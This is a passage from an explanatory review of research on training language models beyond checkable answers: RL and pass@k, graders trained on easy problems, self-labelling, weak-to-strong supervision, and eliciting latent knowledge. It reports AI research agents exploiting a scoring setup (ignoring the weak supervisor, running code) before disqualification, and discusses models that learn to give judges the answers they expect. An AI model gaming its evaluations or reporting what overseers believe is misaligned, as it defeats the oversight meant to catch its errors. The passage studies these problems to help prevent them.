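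Yue and colleagues also found that the original models assigned reasonably high probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find good solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones, and may cause it to lose some. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could increase the number of problems a model solved at all.

One objection to pass@k is that a model with many attempts may reach the right answer by luck. This is a serious problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the problems that a model rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Luck therefore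 can't explain all the correct answers, but the AIME sample is very small. The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

Other researchers argue that Yue and colleagues tested the wrong kind of task, because pretraining covers mathematics and programming heavily and may leave little for reinforcement learning to add. Zhang and colleagues could test this directly because they controlled everything their small models learned from. They pretrained the models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if the steps were also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

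On problems within the pretraining range, no version of this training improved pass@128. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, pass@128 always improved, by up to 42%, after training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve within 128 attempts. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not give the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on questions that a model usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right, and choosing new ones as it improves.

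In another experiment, they found that the model needs enough exposure to a new context during pretraining for reinforcement learning to carry its skills over. They varied the share of pretraining data made up of very simple problems set in a second, unfamiliar context. With 0.1% or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that context. With 1%, it worked even on problems with 20 operations.

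The Manufactoria result is the most striking evidence for new abilities, because the success rate rose from zero in 128 attempts to nearly 100% without a teacher. If the zero covers all 100 test puzzles, the original model failed 12,800 times. That doesn't prove it could never succeed, but so many failures would be unlikely if its success rate were above roughly 1 in 4,000. In *H1*, the model trained on increasingly long chains also beat the original at pass@128 on chains of six to eight problems, while the model trained on single problems did not.

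Two studies from 2026 used competition mathematics. In one, Cai and colleagues compared plain reinforcement learning with a curriculum on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each of the curriculum's three rounds, they used 256 attempts per question to find the limit of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 questions near that limit, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points.

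This improvement can't settle the dispute, because the teacher's solutions brought in at least a little outside knowledge. Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for mathematical reasoning, got only 15% on MATH-500 with one attempt, so something in the test, such as a length limit, may have lowered its score. Part of the gain could then come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Of the 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts, the models solved 226 after training on the curriculum, but they failed 38 cases that the original models could solve.

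In the most recent study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with plain reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The results support Yue and colleagues' basic comparison but complicate their interpretation.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
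| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Original with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The last row comes from running both models side by side. The original model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the trained model's token was used. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the original to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy by more than half, so the benefit apparently came from stopping to check at the right points.

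With 256 attempts, the combination of the original and trained models solved more problems than the trained model alone, though its lead over the original could be due to chance. So the trained model had learned choices that were useful on hard problems, even though its pass@256 showed no gain, possibly because its answers had become less varied. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning, since the combination is a different system from either model, and no finite number of attempts can show everything a model could produce.

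Plain reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model's existing abilities more reliable on familiar kinds of mathematics. When the tasks are unfamiliar and training includes intermediate questions or partial credit, it can teach a model to solve problems well beyond those it could previously solve in any realistic number of attempts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so it is uncertain how far it applies to the much larger models that companies now train with far more reinforcement learning.

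A tie at pass@256 also understates the benefit of greater reliability. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 answers is right, but a right answer is useful only if somebody can pick it out. Without an answer key, a simple alternative is to take the most common of several answers. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this with 16 attempts per problem, the original model got about 17% of the AIME problems right and the trained model about 26%.

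## Can a model learn harder questions when nobody supplies correct answers?

A model can learn harder questions to some extent without correct answers. Developers can instead train it on its own answers, a weaker model's answers, or scores from a grader trained on easier questions. All of these have worked in experiments, but errors in the substitute usually limit what the model learns. Most of the experiments also used correct answers for some purpose, such as deciding when to stop training.

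### A grader trained on easy questions

A reward model is trained to score answers. It is usually a language model with an added output that gives a number instead of a word. An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions marked right or wrong by their final answer. A process reward model learns from marks on individual steps, so it can score each step of a solution. People can supply the step marks, or a program can estimate them by having a model finish the solution many times from each step and counting how often the final answer is correct.

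The simplest use of a reward model is re-ranking, which leaves the question-answering model unchanged. The model attempts a question many times, and the scores help to choose among the attempts. Suppose six attempts reach three different answers:

| Final answer | Scores of the attempts that reach it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting ignores the scores and picks the most common answer, 12. Best-of-n picks the answer from the single highest-scoring attempt, 20. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and picks the one with the highest total, 15. A single attempt that is scored too high can decide a best-of-n choice but has less influence on a weighted vote.

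Sun and colleagues tested whether a grader like this still works on problems harder than any it learned from. They used the 7- and 34-billion-weight versions of Llemma, a mathematics model. Both the question-answering models and the reward models learned only from solutions to MATH competition problems at levels 1 to 3. For levels 4 and 5, the researchers supplied the questions without solutions or answers.

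The 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on a 500-problem test with 1,024 attempts per problem and re-ranking. Models of that size trained on the same levels scored at most 46.0% with majority voting over 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning with a process reward model raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above 33.0%, the previous best result from reinforcement learning on all five levels.

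These scores cover all five levels, however, and most of the gain from reinforcement learning came on the easy ones. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5. The test has about 262 problems at those two levels, so the model solved roughly three more of them. Training only on easy questions, with their correct answers as the reward, gave 15.3%, so adding hard questions and the grader helped the model solve about two more problems. With another training algorithm, iterative DPO, adding the hard questions lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%.

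The evidence from re-ranking is better. Weighted voting beat majority voting by a wider margin on harder problems, and even a 7-billion-weight grader improved the answers of the 34-billion-weight model. Results were similar on programming problems, where an outcome reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs from a 34-billion-weight Code Llama model. On interview-level problems, 10.7% of the chosen programs were fully correct, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote a single program in the usual way. On competition-level problems, the share was 3 out of 100, compared with 1 out of 100.

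A grader trained on easy problems could often recognise a good solution to a hard problem if the model had already produced one. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that such a grader can train a model to produce good solutions more often.

### Why judging may carry over better than answering

A model has to get every step right to write a correct ten-step solution, but a grader can reject a flawed one by detecting a single wrong step. Many steps in a level-5 solution, such as expanding a bracket, also appear in level-2 solutions. In re-ranking, the grader's scores don't need to be accurate, as long as right solutions tend to score higher than wrong ones.

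*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It calls a reward function $r$ a verifier with margin $\delta$ if

$$r(x,y^+)\ge r(x,y^-)+\delta$$

for every question $x$, right answer $y^+$ and wrong answer $y^-$. A language model can act as its own reward model if the score of an answer is the logarithm of how much training has raised its probability. The paper proves that a model can be a verifier in this sense even if the probability of right answers has grown by no more than a constant factor. For example, training might raise the probability of a right answer from one in a billion to two in a billion and leave the wrong answers about where they were. The right answer then scores higher by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, although the model will practically never write it.

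This shows that a model can learn to judge without learning to answer, but not that a grader trained on easy questions will judge hard ones well. A solution to a hard question may fail because of a false claim about an advanced concept that never comes up in easy questions. A research plan can be wrong even if each of its steps looks reasonable.

### What goes wrong when a model optimises for the grader

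A grader becomes less reliable on hard questions even if its own error rates stay the same. Suppose it accepts a right solution with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and the model's attempts are right with probability $p$. The share of accepted solutions that are right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}.$$

A very good grader might accept 90% of correct solutions ($a=0.9$) and only 0.1% of wrong ones ($f=0.001$). If one attempt in ten is correct, 99% of the solutions it accepts are correct, but that share falls to about 8% if only one attempt in 10,000 is correct. Sampling more attempts doesn't raise that share, because the number of wrong solutions accepted grows in proportion to the number of correct ones.

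Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by changing what the model writes. If the grader scores solutions that skip a difficult step slightly too high, training makes those solutions more common. The score keeps rising while accuracy can stall or fall, which is called over-optimisation. Sun and colleagues suspect that it also explains why best-of-n did worse than weighted voting in their experiments.

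A developer without correct answers can see only that the score is rising. Sun and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its accuracy on 500 validation problems, which covered all five difficulty levels. Correct answers to hard problems therefore helped determine when training stopped, even though the models never trained on those answers.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a much stronger grader, built on Qwen3-32B. The paper compares models trained by reinforcement learning with this grader, which didn't see a reference answer, to models trained by reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers against a reference. The table gives the models' scores.

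| Source of the reward | Trained on answers that are easy to check | Trained on answers that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Program with reference answers | 39.63 | 35.67 |
| Learned grader | 41.18 | 43.41 |

The learned grader did better on both kinds of question, and its advantage was much larger where the program often misjudged answers. Training the grader on attempts by the model it would score also helped, adding about 2 points compared with prompting Qwen3-32B to grade.

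These results are encouraging for learned graders, but "hard to check" here means that a simple program can't reliably determine whether two answers match, not that the question is harder to solve. The experiment therefore can't show how well a grader judges answers to questions harder than those it was trained on.

### Training on the model's own answers

A model that is usually right on questions slightly harder than its training questions can label those questions itself. Lee and colleagues tested this with a small network of 14 million weights that learned to add numbers written with their digits reversed. They used the following procedure:

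1. Train the network on 2 million correctly answered sums of numbers with up to 16 digits.
2. Generate 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers and record the network's own answers.
3. Continue training on all the data so far, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch.
4. Repeat with numbers one digit longer.

After 84 rounds, the network added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it correct answers for numbers longer than 16 digits. With the same method, a network that could copy strings of 10 digits learned to copy strings of more than 120. Neither task required filtering the network's answers.

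On harder tasks, the method failed unless the researchers removed bad answers. A network trained on ordinary addition with up to 10 digits got worse after a few rounds. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues started with numbers of up to five digits and had the network write out the intermediate results. After seven rounds without filtering, it correctly multiplied 13.7% of pairs of six-digit numbers. Networks that found paths through mazes also got worse as the paths grew longer.

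A network's wrong answers in one round become training data for the next, which makes its answers to longer problems worse. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Suppose each round passes on all earlier errors and adds fresh errors to 1% of the remaining correct labels. The share of correct labels after $r$ rounds is then $0.99^r$, which is about 60% after 50 rounds and 43% after 84. Keeping 99% of the labels correct for 84 rounds would require a fresh error rate of about 0.01% per round.

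Real networks don't always pass on all their errors. Lee and colleagues found that further training made a network more likely to repeat its mistakes on sums it had labelled wrongly, but it could still learn the general procedure from the other examples. It also tolerated more wrong labels after 20 rounds than after 5. Random numbers used as labels did less damage than realistic mistakes, such as dropping a digit near the end or being off by one. This makes sense because random errors have no pattern to learn, while a consistent mistake can look like part of the procedure.

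When a model trains on its own answers, its accuracy in the first few rounds matters a lot. Lee and colleagues trained ten networks to add numbers of up to 10 digits, then measured their accuracy on 11-digit sums. Networks that scored below 98% got worse at both 11- and 12-digit sums when trained on more of their own answers. For the better networks, the amount of data had no clear effect.

### Filtering by length and by agreement

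Wrong answers to longer problems were often too short, because the network had left out digits or steps. Lee and colleagues therefore deleted answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. For ordinary addition, this filter kept accuracy above 98% for numbers up to 70 digits. It needs no answer key, but it depends on knowing that longer problems should have longer answers, and there is no similar way to predict how long the correct answer to a research question should be.

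Agreement between models is a more general filter. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them gave it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. When they also used the length filter, the method reached almost perfect accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit products.

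Voting is powerful when models make different mistakes. If five models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$0.9^5+5(0.9^4)(0.1)+10(0.9^3)(0.1^2)\approx 0.991.$$

A majority vote therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to about 1%. In long multiplications, several models are especially unlikely to make different mistakes and reach the same wrong number.

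But voting can't correct mistakes that all the models share, so even a partial overlap in their errors limits its accuracy. Suppose five models each get 10% of the questions wrong. On 5% of the questions they all give the same wrong answer, and their other errors are independent. The vote is then right about 95% of the time, and adding a hundred similar models would hardly improve it. Language models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes, and a unanimous vote doesn't reveal them.

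Filtering by agreement can also remove the questions from which the model could learn the most. If each of five networks independently had a 31% chance of answering any question correctly, at least four would be right on only about 3.5% of the questions. In reality, some questions are easier than others, so more would pass, but these would mostly be the easier ones.

Voting can be compared with a real check on mazes, because a program can easily test whether each move follows a connection and whether the path ends in the right place. Lee and colleagues found that keeping only unanimous answers from three networks worked about as well as using this program. In one set of experiments with growing mazes, more than 99.7% of the networks' labels stayed correct. Checking every move also worked much better than checking only the end point, which is a small piece of evidence for grading the steps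 as well as the result.

Other researchers let models write their own questions too. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) describes R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes questions and another tries to solve them. The system rewards the writer for questions on which the solver agrees with its own majority answer about half the time. Majority answers become less reliable as labels when the questions get harder, because the leading answer in a split vote may be correct or may be a common mistake. STP, a system for proving mathematical statements, avoids this problem by using a formal proof checker to test every proof.

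Lee and colleagues' method needs a supply of questions only slightly harder than the last ones, which are easy to produce in arithmetic but not in most other subjects. In one experiment, the network reached ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41 when they added several levels of difficulty at a time. They used an answer key to measure the network's accuracy and decide how many levels each round could safely add, and they note that a practical version would need another way to decide.

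### Labels from a weaker model

A model can also learn from a weaker model's answers to hard questions. This is the weak-to-strong design that Burns and colleagues introduced, with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. Their measure of success is

$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

where "weak" is the supervisor's score, "weak-to-strong" is the score of the larger model trained on its labels, and "strong ceiling" is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. A larger model that only copied its supervisor would recover none of the gap.

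The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about 10 million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 yes/no language tasks, the larger model almost always outperformed its supervisor. It recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest models often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, it recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size but almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. The results were worst for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where the larger model usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

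This last task matters because developers use models trained on it as reward models. A reward model trained on a weak supervisor's labels would grade poorly, and training against it could make the errors worse.

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by letting the larger model disagree with its supervisor. They trained it to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x),f_w(x))+\alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x),\hat f(x)),$$

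where CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. Here $f(x)$ is the larger model's predicted probability, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label and $\hat f(x)$ is the larger model's own prediction turned into a definite yes or no. The second term trains the model on its own answers, so a confident model can resist a wrong label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method made little difference, or even did harm, when the two models were similar in size.

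It also used information that may be missing in practice. Burns and colleagues balanced the tasks so that half of the correct answers were "yes", and set the cut-off for $\hat f(x)$ accordingly.

In chess, correct answers to easy questions weren't a good alternative to weak labels. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles with low difficulty ratings and tested them on very hard ones. The models did about as well as with no training, or slightly worse. But some models trained on labels from much weaker supervisors also did worse than with no training. The "performance gap recovered" metric doesn't show such losses.

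### Which mistakes the stronger model copies

When the supervisor was much weaker, the larger model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

The pattern of errors in the labels matters as much as their number. Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. Students averaged out random mistakes and became much more accurate than their labels, but they copied most of the mistakes when they could predict them perfectly. In an extreme test, each question included a sentence giving the weak model's opinion. Students trained on that model's labels recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about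 20% without the sentence.

In most of the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading, because future models may be very good at predicting what people would say. A model trained on human judgements could then learn to give the answer its judges expect, even when they are wrong.

How well weak supervision works also seems to depend on what the stronger model learned in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Pythia-6.9B from 154 stages of its pretraining and versions of OLMo-7B from 317 stages. They trained each version on a smaller model's judgements of which answers were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions did no better than the smaller model. Later versions outperformed it, but the improvement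 eventually levelled off.

Their theory gives a possible reason for this limit. In a simplified model of training, the student's expected squared distance from the correct solution after $T$ steps is at most about

$$(1-c)^T D_0+\left[1-(1-c)^T\right]D_\infty,$$

where $c$ is a small positive number. The first term, which depends on the starting distance $D_0$, shrinks with training. The limit $D_\infty$ includes a part proportional to the square of the supervisor's systematic bias, and more training doesn't remove it. The theory applies only if pretraining has already brought the student fairly close to the right solution. Real language models are more complicated, but the experiments fit the idea that weak labels mostly elicit what a model has already learned.

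### Learning when to trust the weaker model

A developer could train the strong model only on the weak model's answers that are likely to be right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this with a small network that estimates whether each answer is correct from the weak model's activations at the end of that answer. They train the network on questions with known answers, use it to score the weak model's answers to new questions, and train the strong model on the highest-scoring answers.

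In the mathematics experiment, the trust function was trained on MATH and then scored answers to Omni-MATH, a set of mostly harder competition problems. The final test used AIME competition problems. The table compares training on trusted answers, on a random selection of the weak model's answers, and on correct answers. All figures are percentages, and all models are from the Qwen3 family.

| Subject (size of weak and strong model, in billions of weights) | Weak model | Strong model before training | Random weak answers | Trusted weak answers | Correct answers |
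|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (0.6 and 14) | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics (1.7 and 8) | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles (0.6 and 14) | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call several of their results near-lossless because trusted answers worked about as well as correct ones. But in general knowledge and mathematics, random answers from the weak model worked nearly as well. In mathematics, only about 69% of the trusted answers were right, and using them instead of random ones added 0.6 points. Much of the improvement apparently didn't require correct answers, perhaps because the training mainly drew out an ability the strong model already had.

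Their measure of recovery, like the supervision gap recovered, uses the strong model's score before training as its baseline. In chess, every model scored zero before training, so part of the recovery may have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

In chess, trusted answers from a very weak model worked better than correct answers, mainly because of the choice of puzzles. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, whereas the comparison with correct answers used a random selection. When the researchers replaced the weak model's moves on the trusted puzzles with the official solutions, the score barely changed, at 43.6%. Random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty helped smaller students but not the one with 14 billion weights, so the trust function must have selected for something besides low difficulty. A few of the weak model's "wrong" moves were also good alternatives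 to the official ones.

In chess, with the smaller OLMo2 model as the teacher, training on trusted answers still worked better than training on random ones. The student with 13 billion weights scored 41.5%, well below the 54.5% it reached after training on correct answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried chaining, in which each trained student becomes the teacher of a larger one. Burns and colleagues had already found that passing labels through models of intermediate size helped in chess, helped little on language tasks, and did not help in predicting human preferences. The new chain began with the 0.6-billion-weight model and ended with the 14-billion-weight one, which solved 48.2% of the puzzles. The same model solved 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model, 39.1% at the end of a chain without filtering, and 40.0% after training on correct answers.

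This chain still depends partly on human answers, because the trust functions were trained on the same kind of chess puzzles they later scored, with known solutions. They carried over reasonably well between sets of questions in the same format, but much less well between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

A developer also has to decide how much trust is enough. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest testing possible thresholds on a small set of questions with known answers. If $\hat r$ is the share of wrong labels among the $n$ test labels above a threshold, the true share is at most

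$$\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If 3% of 200 labels are wrong, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 12%. With 1,000 labels, it is about 7%. In their chess example, a target of at most 10% wrong labels left about 16% of the data. The guarantee holds only if the test questions resemble the new ones, which is difficult to arrange for questions that nobody has solved.

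### Copying what the weaker model learned

A stronger model can get worse by imitating a weaker one. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that a 7-billion-weight reasoning model scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, but fell to about 50% after learning to match the word choices of a 1.5-billion-weight teacher. The teacher scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning.

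The teacher had nevertheless improved greatly from its own starting score of 28.5%. Feng and colleagues therefore transferred only the change that reinforcement learning had made. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, this change is

$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x),$$

where the two probabilities come from the small model after and before reinforcement learning. The larger model writes its own answers, and training encourages the tokens that had become more likely in the small model. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its original behaviour.

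With this method, the larger model's score rose to 63.1%. An even stronger model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 72.5% to 77.6%. These results fit the formula given earlier for reinforcement learning with a penalty. In the ideal case, the change in log-probability equals the reward divided by the strength of the penalty, apart from a constant for each question. Comparing the two small models therefore roughly shows what training rewarded.

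The small model had learned from checkable rewards, so correct answers were still necessary. The method mainly saves computation. It could also help with harder questions if what the small model learns from easy ones is useful to the larger model on hard ones, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that separately.

### Using AI to improve weak supervision

AI agents have also searched for better ways to train on weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their results. The supervisor was a chat model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

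Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% after another five days, at a cost of about \$18,000. Several of their methods combined the weak labels with signals from the strong model. One gave more weight to a label when it matched a pattern in the strong model's activations.

The agents didn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score for how well these matched the correct ones. The 97% therefore comes from a search guided by the answer key, and some of it may reflect luck or features of that test. Some agents exploited the scoring directly. On a mathematics task, one agent ignored the weak supervisor and chose the most common answer because it was usually right. On a programming task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers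 detected and disqualified these entries.

Performance on new tasks is better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on judging mathematical solutions and 47% on judging programs. The programming test included problems harder than those in training, so it tested the effects of weak labels and greater difficulty together. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse in programming. Wen and colleagues attribute the programming result to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code.

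Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they extracted the model's own judgements poorly, since they only asked it to choose between two answers without reasoning first. They could tell that the method hadn't worked because they had a test with known answers.

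## Does a model trained on checkable questions tell the truth on uncheckable ones?

A model trained on checkable questions may not tell the truth on uncheckable ones, even when it has the information needed to answer correctly. Training rewards the answers that the checker accepts. These answers are nearly always true on easy questions, but they can be false on hard ones. The methods researchers have tested so far do not reliably keep a model truthful when that happens.

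### Ability and honesty

An answer is dishonest, in the sense used here, if it conflicts with information the model has or presents a guess as established fact. A wrong answer can also be an honest mistake, and a model that never learned a fact can only make a mistake about it. An accuracy score counts both mistakes and dishonest answers as errors.

AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, partly separates ability from honesty by measuring how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partly wrong answers and refusals. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives rates of about 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model that knows more can have a worse rate. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 34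 wrongly and declines 6 has a rate of 85%, while one that answers 50 correctly, answers 18 wrongly and declines 32 has a rate of 36%.

Some of those wrong answers are probably sincere mistakes, so the rate doesn't measure honesty alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes closer to measuring honesty. It reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often.

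### Two rules that fit the same training data

Suppose a person labels a number as prime if it is 2, 3 or 5, or if it can't be divided by any of them. This method gives the right label for every number from 2 to 48. A model trained on those 47 labels could learn either to identify primes or to predict how the person would label a number.

| Number | Is it prime? | Labeller's answer | In the training data? |
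|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | No | Yes |
| 47 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 49 (7 × 7) | No | Yes | No |
| 91 (7 × 13) | No | Yes | No |
| 97 | Yes | Yes | No |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so we can't tell from the training error which one the model has learned. They disagree on only ten of the 152 numbers from 49 to 200. A model that had learned the labeller's rule would be right on the other 142, and a quick check could easily miss the problem. But 10 of the 41 numbers it called prime would not be prime.

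*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this argument about AI systems whose actions people can't follow. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a complicated series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on situations simple enough for them to tell what happened.

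An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, would translate the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator would look for the diamond and say whether it is inside the vault. Another reporter, the human simulator, would answer with what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give the same answers in all the simple situations. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

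Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse. If the person in the prime-number example also labels 49, the label will be wrong, and training will penalise the truthful rule for giving the correct answer.

### Which rule would a model learn?

When several rules fit the data equally well, training tends to find the ones that are easiest for the network to learn, although Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the choice between the rules to a coin flip. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible at first sight that this tendency favours honesty. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the most natural way to answer may be to report it.

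In the prime number example, a network could learn either rule. Three divisions take less computation than a full primality test, so a network trained from scratch might well learn the labeller's rule. A network that already computes primality for another purpose could learn the truthful rule very easily. A pretrained language model has probably learned a lot about both the world and what people believe, so either rule would be fairly easy for it to learn.

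Developers could try to favor a truthful reporter, for instance by rewarding answers that depend more on the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the state without being any more truthful.

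Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they found one plausible way it could fail. Their argument shows that honest training data can produce a dishonest model, but not how often it will.

Testing this requires questions on which the truth differs from what the labeller believes. The researcher has to know the truth, and the training data must not reveal whether the model should follow the truth or the labeller's beliefs. Burns and colleagues came close in the earlier test, where they put a weak model's opinion into each question, but the training labels contained that model's mistakes, so training favoured copying them. A cleaner test would train the stronger model only on questions the weak model had answered correctly, then test it on those the weak model had got wrong.

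### Labels without a labeller

If the danger is that a model learns to imitate its labeller, one solution is to do without a labeller. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It looks for labels that fit together so well that the model can predict each one from all the others. For a set $D$ of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

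$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a label after seeing the other labelled examples, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. Without this second term, giving every example the same label can produce a high score, because such labels are very easy to predict.

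Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely after seeing the others.
3. Fix any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
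5. Repeat, sometimes returning to old examples to correct them, and then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The table gives test accuracy for Llama 3.1 models after fine-tuning on different labels. In the Alpaca row, each reference label comes from one crowd worker. The last column is for CCS, an older unsupervised method that reads answers from a model's activations.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels | CCS |
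|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

The last task is the best test of whether the model imitates people, because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time, while the model trained on its own labels did about as well as one trained on the authors' self-reported gender. The model clearly wasn't just repeating what those annotators would have said. TruthfulQA also tests whether a model gives true answers rather than common misconceptions, but it is public, so its answers may have been in the pretraining data. The Alpaca result is weak evidence about honesty because the test counts the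 majority opinion of four people as the right answer.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A Claude 4 Opus reward model scored the answers, and its ratings may not match their correctness.

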